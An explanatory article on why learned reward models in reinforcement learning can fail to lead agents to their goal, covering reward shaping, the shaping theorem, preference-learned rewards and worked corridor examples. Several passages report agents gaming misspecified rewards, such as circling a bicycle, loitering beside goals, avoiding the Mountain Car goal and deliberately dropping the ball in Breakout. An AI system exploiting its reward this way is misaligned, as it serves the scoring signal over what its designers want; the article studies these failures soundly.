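# Why learned reward models can fail to guide an agent toward its goal

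## What is a learned reward, and what does it mean for it to point toward a goal?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number, and in the classic examples a person writes the rule that produces it, such as one point for a win at chess and minus one for a loss. For many tasks, such as judging from camera images whether a robot has folded a shirt well, that rule is hard to write. Engineers instead train a neural network, called a reward model, to score the robot's behaviour, and they use its scores as the reward. These scores are estimates, and they may fall, stop rising or peak while the robot still has work to do. A robot trained on them may then never finish the task.

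### The basic terms

The agent is the learner, and the environment is everything outside the agent's control. At each time step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. It then receives a reward and a new state. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto describe this setup in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their standard textbook. A policy is the agent's rule for acting, which assigns a probability to each possible action in each state. An episode is one attempt at the task from start to finish.

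What the agent maximises is the return, the sum of all the rewards to come, with later ones counting for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the tenth step adds 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, to the return. The value of a state is the expected return from that state onward under a given policy. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines the advantage of an action as the expected return after taking that action and then following the policy, minus the value of the state. Under the best possible policy, the best action has an advantage of zero and every worse action has a negative advantage.

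Reward and value are easy to confuse, but Sutton and Barto's golf example shows the difference. The reward is −1 for every stroke, wherever the ball is. The value of a position is minus the number of strokes still needed to reach the hole. For a player who uses only a putter, the value is −1 on the green, −2 within one putt of the green, and −6 at the tee. The value therefore rises as the ball approaches the hole, even though the reward for each stroke stays the same.

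A sparse reward is zero except when the agent succeeds. It is simple to specify but hard to learn from, because an agent that has never succeeded has had no reward to learn from. A dense reward is given at every step and depends on what the agent has just done. For a robot learning to walk, it might be proportional to the robot's forward motion. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a signal at the end cannot show whether a given action moved the task forward, changed nothing or undid earlier work.

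Dense rewards can greatly improve learning. *Event2Reward* (2026) describes a reward model whose progress estimates serve as a dense reward on real robots. After 30 minutes of training, average success reached 60.0 per cent on three precise insertion tasks and 90.0 per cent on three object-handling tasks, which was 36.7 and 23.3 percentage points higher than with a sparse reward and the same training time. *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026) compared several rewards on a simulated task of opening a microwave door. One was RoboReward, a model that grades the whole video from 1 to 5 at the end of an attempt. This grade worked better than a plain success-or-failure reward but worse than every method that gave rewards at each step.

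Sutton and Barto advise against rewarding intermediate achievements. A chess program rewarded for taking pieces might learn to take pieces and lose the game. In their view, the reward should express what the designer wants done and leave the agent to find out how. Dense rewards speed up learning, but the designer must also ensure that the intermediate rewards lead the agent toward the goal. A learned dense reward relies on a neural network for this.

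### Where reward models come from

The true reward is the one that expresses what the designers want, whether or not anyone has written it down. The predicted reward is the number the reward model puts out in its place. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, survey the ways of getting from people's wishes to such a model. Four matter here:

- Human preferences: people watch pairs of short clips and pick the better one, and the training procedure fits a network whose total score tends to be higher for the clip they picked.
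- Demonstrations: an expert performs the task, and the network learns a score under which the expert's behaviour looks good, or learns to estimate how far through the demonstration each frame comes.
- Examples of success: the designer supplies pictures or descriptions of the finished state, and the network scores how closely the present state matches or how far away it is.
- Pretrained vision-language models: a network that has already learned from large collections of images and text scores how well the camera image fits a sentence such as "the cup is on the shelf", or estimates how complete the task is.

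None of these guarantees that the network has learned the rule its makers intended. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) tested an unusually favourable case, training a reward model directly on the true reward in a small grid world where the agent earns 1 for reaching and covering a goal block and 0 otherwise. The model's predictions closely matched the true reward on scenes like those in training. But the network had learned to output 0 whenever a goal block was visible anywhere and 1 when none was. This rule agrees with the true reward because the agent hides the block by standing on it. When the researchers deleted the block from the picture, the predicted reward went to about 1, even though the agent was nowhere near a goal. Agents trained on this model did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward, even in a version with two goals,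 so a wrong rule need not do harm. The researchers suggest that it would do harm in a world containing an object that erases the goal blocks, because an agent trained there on the learned reward would head for that object.

*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 114 methods for robots and found that outputs of the same form have different meanings. A single score may be a probability of success, the fraction of the task completed, a measure of which attempt a judge would prefer, or an expected return. These scores need not all change in the same way as an agent approaches its goal. A success probability may reasonably stay near zero until late, while a progress score, which usually runs from 0 to 1, should rise throughout.

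### What "rises toward the goal" means

A direct route to a goal is a sequence of states s₀, s₁, …, s_T in which s_T is the goal and each state is one step closer than the last, so s_t has T − t steps remaining. A predicted reward r̂ rises toward the goal along this route if r̂(s_{t+1}) > r̂(s_t) at every step, which means that states with fewer steps remaining always score higher. Only the order matters, so scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 rise toward the goal, as do scores of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9.

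The definition counts steps because distance in space can give a different order. Suppose a robot in a maze moves one cell at a time, north, south, east or west. Its goal is two cells east, with a wall in the cell between. The wall runs a long way south, but to the north it ends after three more cells. The shortest way round is four steps north, two east and four south.

| Position on the route | Steps remaining | Straight-line distance to goal |
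|---|---|---|
| Start, against the wall | 10 | 2.00 |
| Two cells north of the start | 8 | 2.83 |
| Level with the gap, still west of the wall | 6 | 4.47 |
| Past the wall, four cells north of the goal | 4 | 4.00 |
| Two cells north of the goal | 2 | 2.00 |
| Goal | 0 | 0.00 |

A reward equal to minus the straight-line distance to the goal falls during the robot's first four steps, even though each step is correct. The cell two steps from the goal gets the same score as the start, and the robot doesn't reach a cell that scores higher than the start until the ninth of its ten steps.

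Hlynsson and Wiskott (2021), in *Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping*, use the example of a wall between agent and goal to argue that distance should be measured by the number of actions left. Their network learns to predict the sparse goal reward, discounted by the number of steps remaining, so a state m steps from the goal has a target of 0.99ᵐ. The training data come from a controller that acts at random, so m counts the steps taken by an agent moving at random, not by one that knows the way.

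The number of steps remaining to a goal depends on the policy taking them. This number is usually called dynamical distance, which *Automatic Goal Generation using Dynamical Distance Learning* (2021) defines as the expected number of steps a policy takes from one state to another, given that it visits both in the same episode. Because the average leaves out attempts that never reach the second state, a risky shortcut can make that state look close. Still, networks can learn dynamical distance well in simple settings. In *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2019), a point robot started from random places all over an S-shaped maze, and the learned distances accounted for the walls, which straight-line distance ignores.

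### Dips, plateaus, local peaks and setbacks

A dip is a stretch of the route where the predicted reward falls although the agent is advancing, as in the first four steps round the wall. A household example is a robot that has gripped a mug badly and must open its hand, draw back and try again. Liang and colleagues use a retraction of this kind to show how much the design of the score matters. A score based on resemblance to the finished scene can drop as the hand withdraws, while one trained on elapsed time can rise whether or not the withdrawal helps.

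A plateau is a region where the predicted reward hardly changes, so it gives the agent no direction. For example, a robot carrying a plate across a kitchen may score 0.5 at every point between the table and the sink. Coarse reward scales produce plateaus easily. When Liang and colleagues tested RoboReward, which uses a five-level scale, on videos of real robots, they found that its grade stayed the same across about three quarters of the one-second intervals in which the state of the task changed. A sparse reward is the extreme case, a single plateau with a step at the end.

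A local peak is a state short of the goal that scores higher than all the states around it. For example, a robot rewarded for bringing a cup closer to a cupboard shelf reaches a local peak when it holds the cup against the closed door, because it has to move the cup away to open the door. The start cell in the maze is also a local peak, because every open neighbour is farther from the goal in a straight line. In *Keeping Your Distance*, Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019) showed the same problem on a warped circular track, where an agent rewarded for closeness to the goal settled at a point where the track bends near the goal.

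A correct score should go down after a setback, which is a real loss of progress, such as a dropped object. The instructions for the reward model in *DenseReward* (2026) divide a handling task into reaching, grasping, lifting, moving and placing. Under these instructions, the score should generally increase from phase to phase and drop at a missed grasp, a collision or a fallen object. *Robometer* (2026) reports this pattern from a trained model, whose progress score climbed, then dropped sharply when the robot let something fall or spilled it. When the robot merely stalled, the score levelled off or wavered, which is also correct.

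A drop in the score does not by itself show that the agent has moved further from its goal. That depends on whether a competent agent would now need more steps to finish. For example, a robot that opens its hand makes progress if its grip was bad but suffers a setback if the grip was good, and the two cases may look nearly identical on camera. Elapsed time does not reliably measure progress either, because in a recording of a robot dropping a cup, the time left in the video keeps shrinking while the cup falls. *Event2Reward* makes this criticism of models trained on elapsed time, which may reward the agent for actions that move it further from the goal.

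That opposite error, in which the score stays the same or rises after a setback, is common. In one of Liang and colleagues' videos, a robot putting books back on a shelf knocks it over after 19.6 seconds, and the correct score drops to zero. Five of the nine reward models they plotted gave a lower score after the fall. Two others ended with a higher score than before it.

### Three uses of one score

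How much these faults matter depends on how the designer uses the reward model's scores. Suppose the model gives five successive states on a route the scores 0.2, 0.5, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, with a dip at the third. Assume also that there is no discounting and that the episode ends at the goal.

The designer can use the score itself as the reward at every step. Moving along the route then earns 0.5, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, a total of 2.6. The dip lowers one reward without making it negative. However, the level of the scores matters a great deal, because an agent that moves to the second state and stays there until it has received six rewards of 0.5 collects 3.0, more than it would get for finishing.

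The designer can instead reward the agent with the change in the score. The same route then earns +0.3, −0.1, +0.3 and +0.3. The dip now penalizes a correct move, but the total is 0.8, the last score minus the first, as it would be without the dip. Waiting earns nothing. Hlynsson and Wiskott reward their agents this way, as does *Event2Reward*, using the discounted form γr̂(s′) − r̂(s) for a move from s to s′. This is potential-based shaping, which adds to an existing reward without changing which policy is best.

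The remaining option is to use the score only to rank finished attempts, not as a reward for the agent. The ranking could be used to choose the best of ten recordings or to discard bad training data, for instance. If it uses the final score, this attempt counts as 1.0 and the dip has no effect. The ranking works as long as better outcomes end with higher scores.

Reward models are currently much better suited to ranking attempts at a task than to rewarding each step. Liang and colleagues tested 27 systems. For the strongest three, the attempt with the highest final score was the most complete one at least three quarters of the time, compared with less than half for a random choice. None of the 27 reliably tracked losses of progress within an attempt. The gap was largest for RoboReward. The tenth of attempts it scored highest contained about twice the usual share of full successes, but it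 detected only about 4 per cent of the moments when progress was lost. Liang and colleagues conclude that a score needs to be more accurate when it is under more optimisation pressure, and training a policy on the score applies the most pressure.

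## Does a reward have to rise toward the goal for an agent to learn?

### A bicycle that went in circles

An agent can earn reward for every metre it moves toward a goal and still never learn to reach it. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) had an agent learn to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal at the same time. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding toward the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. On each lap it earned reward while heading toward the goal and lost none while heading back.

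Klassen (2016), in lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a row of states. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step toward the goal. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so going forward and back gives a total of 1. Without discounting, an agent that moves back and forth between two states forever collects more reward than any agent that reaches the goal.

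Newer algorithms have the same problem. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents with PPO, a common algorithm that adjusts a policy in small steps from batches of recent experience. The agents had to cross a small grid through the single opening in a line of wall or lava, and could see only the area around them. Some agents received a bonus whenever their straight-line distance to the goal fell, and nothing when it rose. None of these 20 agents learned its task. Other agents received the same bonus but also a penalty whenever the distance rose. After training, they reached the goal in 97 per cent of tests with the wall and 61 per cent with the lava.

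### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) put this repair in an exact form in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, the paper that Klassen's slides present. They attach a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state s. When the agent moves from s to s′, the designer adds the following amount to the true reward:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor of the original task. By the theorem, a policy is optimal with this addition if and only if it is optimal without it.

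To see why, take an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T. The discounted sum of the additions is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, as does the term for every other state between the first and the last. If the potential of the final state is zero, this telescoping sum leaves only −Φ(s₀). The agent does not choose where it starts, so the addition changes every policy's return by the same amount and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. In an episode that never ends, γ^T shrinks to zero and the result is the same if the potentials are bounded.

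Klassen presents a proof based on single actions instead. An agent that takes some action in state s and acts optimally from then on can expect a certain return. Shaping lowers that return by Φ(s) whichever action the agent takes, so the best action in each state doesn't change.

Neither proof requires Φ to be accurate or to rise toward the goal, so a potential can have dips, plateaus and local peaks without changing which policy is best. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this when it uses potentials from pretrained models, since even an incorrect potential preserves the ranking of policies.

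Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows enough about the task to rule this out. Some other additions are harmless in particular tasks, but the designer has to check, and few seem to. Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and found that 13 used shaping. None of the eight shaped rewards that Knox could reconstruct in full used a recognised method of keeping the best policy unchanged.

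### A corridor with a dip

The theorem covers a potential added to a true reward, but designers often use a reward model's score as the whole reward. A corridor of seven cells is enough to compare the two. At each step, the agent moves one cell left or right or stays put. Cell 6 is the goal, and reaching it ends the episode. The agent's reward at each step is the score of the cell it enters or stays in, and the discount factor is 0.9.

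| Cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 (goal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores with a dip | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Scores without a dip | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

With the first row of scores, cell 2 is a local peak. An agent standing there has three plans worth comparing:

- Staying in cell 2 forever earns 0.35 / (1 − 0.9) = 3.5.
- Walking to the goal earns 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.81 × 0.60 + 0.729 × 1.00 = 1.685.
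- Walking to cell 5 and staying there earns 0.20 + 0.27 + 0.81 × 6.0 = 5.33.

Finishing the task is the worst of the three options. Which of the other two the agent chooses depends on how far ahead it looks. Over the next two steps, staying in cell 2 earns 0.665 and walking on earns 0.47. Over three steps, walking on earns slightly more, 0.956 against 0.949. A learner that judges its actions by only the next one or two rewards therefore stays in cell 2, the local peak. With a discount factor below about 0.56, staying there is the best policy.

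Looking further ahead gets the learner across the dip, but it also makes the learner stay beside the goal instead of entering it. In cell 5, the learner can collect 0.60 at every step, worth 6.0 in total, or take a single reward of 1.00 and end the episode.

### A score that rises at every step

Suppose the engineers retrain the reward model and remove the dip, so that the score rises at every step, as in the second row of the table. This makes loitering more attractive than it was before. Staying in cell 5 now earns 0.70 / (1 − 0.9) = 7.0, while finishing earns 1.0.

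In general, an agent gets more reward by finishing than by waiting one step short of the goal only if the reward at the goal exceeds r / (1 − γ), where r is the reward for each step of waiting and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, the reward at the goal must be more than ten times the reward in the cell beside it, and with γ = 0.99, more than a hundred times. A progress score with a maximum of 1 can meet this condition only if the state just before success scores close to zero.

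The problem arises because the episode ends at the goal. If the agent could stay in cell 6 and collect 1.00 at every step, it would earn 10.0 there and have good reason to leave cell 5. A direct score is therefore safer in tasks where the agent has to hold a final position, such as keeping a pole upright, than in tasks that end on completion.

Designers have met this problem in practice and written rules against it. Mirowski, Grimes and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map*, trained agents to navigate street photographs of London, Paris and New York. They gave part of the goal reward early, once the agent came within 200 metres of its destination. To stop the agent from circling the goal to collect more of this reward, they gave it only once at each location, and only when the agent was getting closer. Bushuyeu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fiatlux*, built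 a simulated task, with episodes of up to 72,000 steps, in which a humanoid robot climbs a ladder and replaces a light bulb. The bulb stays in its socket once the robot has fitted it, so rewarding the robot at every step for having it there would favour waiting over finishing the job. The designers therefore give each completion bonus only once, on the first step at which the robot has earned it.

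A rising reward is not necessary either. In Sutton and Barto's golf example, the reward never changes, yet a player who maximises it reaches the hole in as few strokes as possible. Reaching the goal can be the best option even if the reward dips along the way. If the designer subtracts 1 from every score in the first row, cell 3 still scores lower than cell 2, but finishing is now best. Walking from cell 2 to the goal returns −1.754, while staying in cell 2 returns −6.5 and loitering in cell 5 returns −4.67.

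Knox explains that subtracting a constant from the reward makes no difference if all possible courses of events from a given state last equally long. But a task that ends at the goal can take more or less time, so positive rewards encourage the agent to prolong the episode, while negative rewards encourage it to finish sooner. With negative rewards, the agent may also learn to end the episode in some other way, such as by falling over, because that stops the losses too.

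### The same scores as a potential

The designer can also use the scores with the dip as a potential, Φ. The agent then receives a true reward of 1 for reaching the goal, plus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for each step from cell s to cell s′. Φ is the reward model's score for each cell except the goal, where the designer sets it to zero regardless of the score.

Walking from cell 2 to the goal takes four steps, so the discounted true reward is 0.9³ = 0.729. By the telescoping sum, shaping subtracts Φ(2) = 0.35, which leaves 0.379. Any plan that never reaches the goal, such as staying in cell 2 forever or walking to cell 5 and staying there, earns no true reward and returns −0.35. The best policy is again to walk to the goal.

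The individual rewards look much less encouraging. The first step, from cell 2 to cell 3, gives 0.9 × 0.20 − 0.35 = −0.17, while staying put gives a smaller penalty of 0.9 × 0.35 − 0.35 = −0.035. The next three steps give 0.07, 0.24 and 0.40, but the agent has to take them to discover this. Even in cell 3 it has a reason to turn back, because the step back to cell 2 gives 0.115 and the step onward gives only 0.07.

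So learning can still stall at the local peak, and how long it stalls depends on the algorithm. A learner that keeps a separate estimate for every action in every cell should eventually leave the peak, because each further wait gives a reward of −0.035 and its estimate for waiting falls toward −0.35. An algorithm that quickly cuts back on actions with poor results may almost stop stepping into cell 3 before it has ever reached the goal.

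*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) describes a known result that helps explain this. For learners that estimate the value of each action, shaping with a fixed potential is equivalent to adding the potential to the initial estimates and then training on the original reward. A dip in the potential is then a poor initial estimate, which the agent can correct only if it collects the necessary experience.

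It is therefore still useful for a potential to rise at every step. Before the final step, moving on earns a higher shaping reward than staying put exactly when Φ(s′) is greater than Φ(s). That reward can still be negative, though. With γ = 0.9, a step from a potential of 0.70 to one of 0.75 gives −0.025. Waiting gives −0.07, so the step is the better choice, but a learner that has not yet tried waiting receives only a penalty for a correct move. Müller and Kudenko show that any continuous positive potential penalizes small enough improvements.

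A rising potential does not guarantee success either. In one of Khabibullaev and Dandekar's experiments, the potential was based on the length of the shortest path around the wall, and the agents saw only a five-by-five-cell area. Three of ten agents got stuck in loops and never learned, although all ten agents without shaping learned. The researchers suspected that the cause was the small positive reward that a negative potential gives for standing still. They raised the potential by a constant so that standing still gave a negative reward, but two of ten agents still failed. The cause of the failures is unknown, and the failure rate is uncertain with so few runs.

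### What the guarantee requires

The guarantee holds only if the agent also receives a true reward. If it received only the shaping rewards, with zero potential at the goal, every policy would have a return of −0.35 from cell 2, and the agent would have no reason to prefer one over another. A potential can therefore help an agent find the true reward, but it can't replace that reward. *Event2Reward* accordingly adds its learned progress rewards to a separate reward for completing the task.

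If the goal keeps its score of 1.00, finishing is again worthwhile even without a separate reward, because walking from cell 2 returns 0.9⁴ × 1.00 − 0.35, or about 0.306. But the reward model's final score then replaces the true reward, so its errors can change which ending the agent prefers. Suppose a side door in cell 2 ends the episode in failure, and the reward model wrongly scores the room behind it at 0.90. Going through the door returns 0.9 × 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.46, so the agent prefers it to the goal. Using a true reward and setting the potential to zero in all final states prevents this.

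Researchers disagree about what the potential should be when a time limit cuts an episode short. Müller and Kudenko hold that it must be zero then too. Khabibullaev and Dandekar do not set it to zero, because with a discount factor of 0.99 and a limit of 324 steps, the leftover term is at most about 4 per cent of the largest potential.

Setting the final potential to zero can also lead an agent to die more often early in training. Khabibullaev and Dandekar's potentials are negative and rise toward zero as the agent approaches the goal, so any step that ends the episode brings a sudden gain. Halfway along the route, stepping into lava earned about 0.5 from their straight-line potential, compared with about 0.12 for the best step toward the goal. Over a whole episode, the discounted shaping rewards add up to the same total whether the agent dies or succeeds, and the true reward makes success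 better, but an untrained agent has not learned that yet. With the wider view of seven by seven cells, 53.3 per cent of episodes in the first 500,000 training steps ended in lava, compared with 22.5 per cent without shaping.

The shaping formula must also use the same discount factor as the agent's return. Suppose the goal in the corridor gives a reward of 0.5 instead of 1, and the designer leaves out γ, so the shaping reward is Φ(s′) − Φ(s). From cell 5, finishing earns 0.5 − 0.60 = −0.10 and waiting earns 0, so the agent waits. With γ included, each step of waiting earns −0.06, for a discounted total of −0.60 if the agent waits forever, so finishing is better.

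### The ideal potential

Some potentials make learning far easier than others. The best candidate is the optimal value function V*, which is the expected return from each state under the best policy. In the corridor with a true reward of 1 at the goal, V* is 1.00 in cell 5, 0.90 in cell 4, 0.81 in cell 3 and 0.729 in cell 2. It is zero at the goal because the agent can earn no further reward there.

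By definition, the value of a state under the best policy is the reward for the best action plus the discounted value of the state it leads to:

V*(s) = r + γV*(s′)

If the designer uses V* as the potential, the agent receives r + γV*(s′) − V*(s) for this action, which is zero by the equation above. A worse action gives a negative result. This quantity is the advantage under the optimal policy, which some reward models trained on human preferences may learn instead of a reward. In tasks that involve chance, the result for this action is zero on average but not necessarily at every step.

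| Action | Scores with a dip as potential | V* as potential |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 2 to cell 3 | −0.170 | 0 |
| Cell 3 to cell 4 | 0.070 | 0 |
| Cell 4 to cell 5 | 0.240 | 0 |
| Cell 5 to goal | 0.400 | 0 |
| Stay in cell 2 | −0.035 | −0.073 |
| Cell 2 back to cell 1 | −0.170 | −0.139 |

The reward in the last column stays at zero all the way to the goal, yet an agent that looks only one step ahead can follow it, because every wrong action immediately gets a negative reward. The value does rise along the route, by a factor of 1/γ at each step before the goal. Someone who plotted this reward against progress would see a flat line and might wrongly conclude that the agent had nothing to learn from.

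*Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (2019) uses the ideal potential as a starting point for learning potentials that carry over between tasks. V* is usually unavailable in advance, since knowing it amounts to having solved the task, but a rough estimate can still help. Klassen describes two grid worlds in which Ng and colleagues tried this. In the simpler one, a move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction, so they estimated the steps remaining as the distance in grid moves divided by 0.8 and used the negative of that number as the potential. In the other, the agent had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal. One potential there depended only on how many flags the agent had collected, so it was flat between flags and jumped at each one. Ng and colleagues report that both distance-based and subgoal-based potentials can cut learning time substantially.

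How well even the ideal potential works depends on the agent's initial estimates of each action's value. Müller and Kudenko used V* as the potential for an agent in a 25-by-25 grid. The agent soon found a good route when its estimates all started at zero, but failed to settle on one within 100,000 steps when they all started at 1 or all at −1. If the estimates start too high, the agent tries every action in turn, because untried actions look better than the zero it gets for a correct move. The agent repeats the first action it tries, even a wrong one, if the estimates start so low that this action looks better than the rest.

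### When the right way leads away from the goal

The choice of potential matters most where the agent has to move away from the goal before it can reach it. In the walled maze described earlier, using minus the straight-line distance to the goal as the potential leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but each of the first four steps of the shortest route gives less reward than standing still. With a potential based on the number of steps remaining, no step of that route gives less reward than standing still.

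Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared these two kinds of potential in the lava world, using the correct formula for both. With the wider view, agents guided by the shortest path around the lava reached the goal in 93 per cent of final tests, compared with 76 per cent for agents without shaping and 61 per cent for agents guided by straight-line distance. The shortest-path agents also learned faster than both other groups, though their lead over the unshaped agents was only just statistically significant with the wider view and clearer with the smaller one. The straight-line potential gave no measurable benefit with either view. Most failures without shaping came from agents that never found the opening, and a distance that ignores the lava does not help them find it.

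The shortest path to a goal is easy to compute on a grid, but in many tasks the designer doesn't know what detours the agent must take. Mountain Car is a standard test of this kind. A car in a valley must reach a goal on one side, but its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so it must first back up the opposite slope to build momentum. The true reward is −1 per step until it reaches the goal. In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) first added a reward for the car's distance from the bottom of the valley, in either direction. The agents climbed higher early in training, but they eventually learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting the added reward. When the researchers used the same distance as a potential, the best policy was again to reach the goal, but the agents learned no better than they did without the added reward. The researchers suggest that the further the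 car has climbed, the larger the penalties it faces when it rolls back, which it must do to build speed.

Müller and Kudenko had more success on the same task using the car's speed as the potential. Speed is what the car needs to get up the hill, whereas height on the wrong side is useful only if the car turns it into speed. Speed is still an imperfect guide, because it falls to zero each time the car changes direction. Müller and Kudenko's agents learned to solve the task reliably with this potential unchanged, but they learned the best policies when the researchers also lowered it by a constant. This added 1 to the reward for every step before the last, offsetting the usual reward of −1. The two teams used different learning algorithms, so the choice of potential may not explain the whole difference in results.

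Another way to allow for detours is to reward the agent only when it beats its own record. Lidayan and colleagues based a potential on the greatest distance from the valley floor that the car had reached so far in training, smoothed over time. The car no longer lost reward for rolling back, and the agents learned to reach the goal sooner. However, a record does not fall after a real setback. Bushuyeu and colleagues reward their robot for each new height it reaches in a separate ladder-climbing task, where a fall ends the episode and carries its own penalty. They avoid this rule for moving bulbs, because a robot could carry the old bulb almost to the disposal crate, drop it, and keep nearly all the reward. Instead, they reward the change in distance, so the robot loses as much by moving away as it gained by moving closer. They also have to choose the direction separately for each part of the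 job, because the robot must move away from the socket to remove the old bulb and toward it to fit the new one.

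## Why can a reward learned from human preferences trap an agent short of the goal?

### From comparisons to a score

People find it hard to score clips of a robot consistently, but much easier to say which of two clips is better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a reward model on such choices in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, and their method became the usual one. The clips were one to two seconds long, and annotators could also call the two equal or say they could not compare them. On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward.

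The reward model gives every step of a clip a predicted reward. Let R_A and R_B be the sums of these rewards over clips A and B. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula for paired contests, turns the two sums into the probability that an annotator prefers A:

P(A over B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

Chess ratings work in a similar way, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting who will win. If R_A is 2 and R_B is 1, the formula gives A a 73 per cent chance. Training adjusts the network to reduce the following loss, summed over all comparisons:

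loss = −[μ log P(A over B) + (1 − μ) log P(B over A)]

Here μ is 1 if the annotator chose A, 0 if they chose B, and 0.5 if they judged them equal. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. So when the annotator chooses B, training lowers R_A and raises R_B.

Comparisons between clips don't fully determine the reward. The formula uses only each clip's total, so scoring a clip's three steps 0, 0 and 1 gives the same prediction as scoring them 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Clips that cut the same events at a different point can distinguish the two, but only if annotators see enough of them. The size of a reward is also hard to recover. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) point out in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* that an annotator gives the same answer whether the two totals are 10 and 11 or 10 and 100. The network can learn the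 difference only if it also gets comparisons with clips whose totals fall in between.

### The free constant

The probability depends only on the difference R_A − R_B. If both clips have L steps, adding a constant c to every step's predicted reward adds cL to both totals and leaves the difference unchanged, so comparisons between clips of equal length cannot determine c. But an agent trained on this reward receives the extra c at every step, so without discounting, its return changes by c times the length of the episode.

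Suppose a robot loses 0.01 for every step, earns 1 for finishing its task and loses 0.5 for falling over. Finishing and falling both end the episode, which otherwise stops after 100 steps. The table gives the undiscounted return from three plans for three values of c.

| Plan | Steps | c = 0 | c = +0.05 | c = −0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish as fast as possible | 10 | 0.90 | 1.40 | −1.10 |
| Wait and finish on the last step | 100 | 0.00 | 5.00 | −20.00 |
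| Fall over at once | 1 | −0.51 | −0.46 | −0.71 |

With c = 0, the best plan is to finish quickly. With the positive c it is to wait, and with the negative c it is to fall over. Yet all three reward models predict the annotators' choices equally well.

Christiano and colleagues set the constant c by convention, shifting the predicted rewards so that their average was zero. They also gave every episode the same length. This makes c harmless, but they did it because the agent can learn something about the task from when an episode ends.

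Even when episodes are all the same length, an agent can still have a reason to loiter. When the learned reward averages zero, any state that scores above average gives the agent a positive reward for as long as it stays there. Removing the ends of episodes can also cause problems. Ibarz and colleagues ran each Atari game straight into the next and gave a small penalty where a game ended. In Seaquest, a submarine game, their agents never learned to resurface, because the reward from spending more time shooting enemies outweighed the penalty.

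Adversarial imitation learning has the same problem with signs, though it uses no preferences. A network called a discriminator estimates the probability D that a move came from an expert rather than the agent, and the agent gets more reward for moves that look like the expert's. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) shows that one common reward, −log(1 − D), is never negative and so favours long episodes, while another, log D, is never positive and so favours short ones.

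In Kostrikov and colleagues' example, an expert takes two steps to reach a goal, while another agent goes back to the start once before finishing. With a discount factor of 0.99, the detour earns less only if the reward for the first step is below about 2 per cent of the reward for the last. With a fully trained discriminator, the figure is about 63 per cent, so the detour earns more. Their remedy is to learn a reward for the state after the episode has ended, instead of leaving it at zero. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) objects that this may not work where an episode can end in several ways, because the agent may then get most of its reward from ending the episode in the wrong way.

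### Reward pits

The free constant would be a problem even if annotators judged every clip perfectly. Other traps come from the way people judge. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on nine Atari games. The agents first imitated an expert player, then trained on a reward model learned from comparisons between clips of 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds. In some runs, paid annotators compared the clips. In others, a program chose whichever clip earned more of the game's own reward.

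The researchers had expected people to do better in games that need a lot of exploration, because people can favour promising behaviour before it earns any points. The annotators did prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. But instead of encouraging exploration, their choices produced what the researchers call "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour. People's labels led to clearly worse results than the program's in three games:

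- In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotators marked down clips in which the character died, although the game does not penalize death. The agent became passive.
- In Breakout and Pong, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. It was then sometimes worth letting the ball drop, because the restart offered an easy hit.

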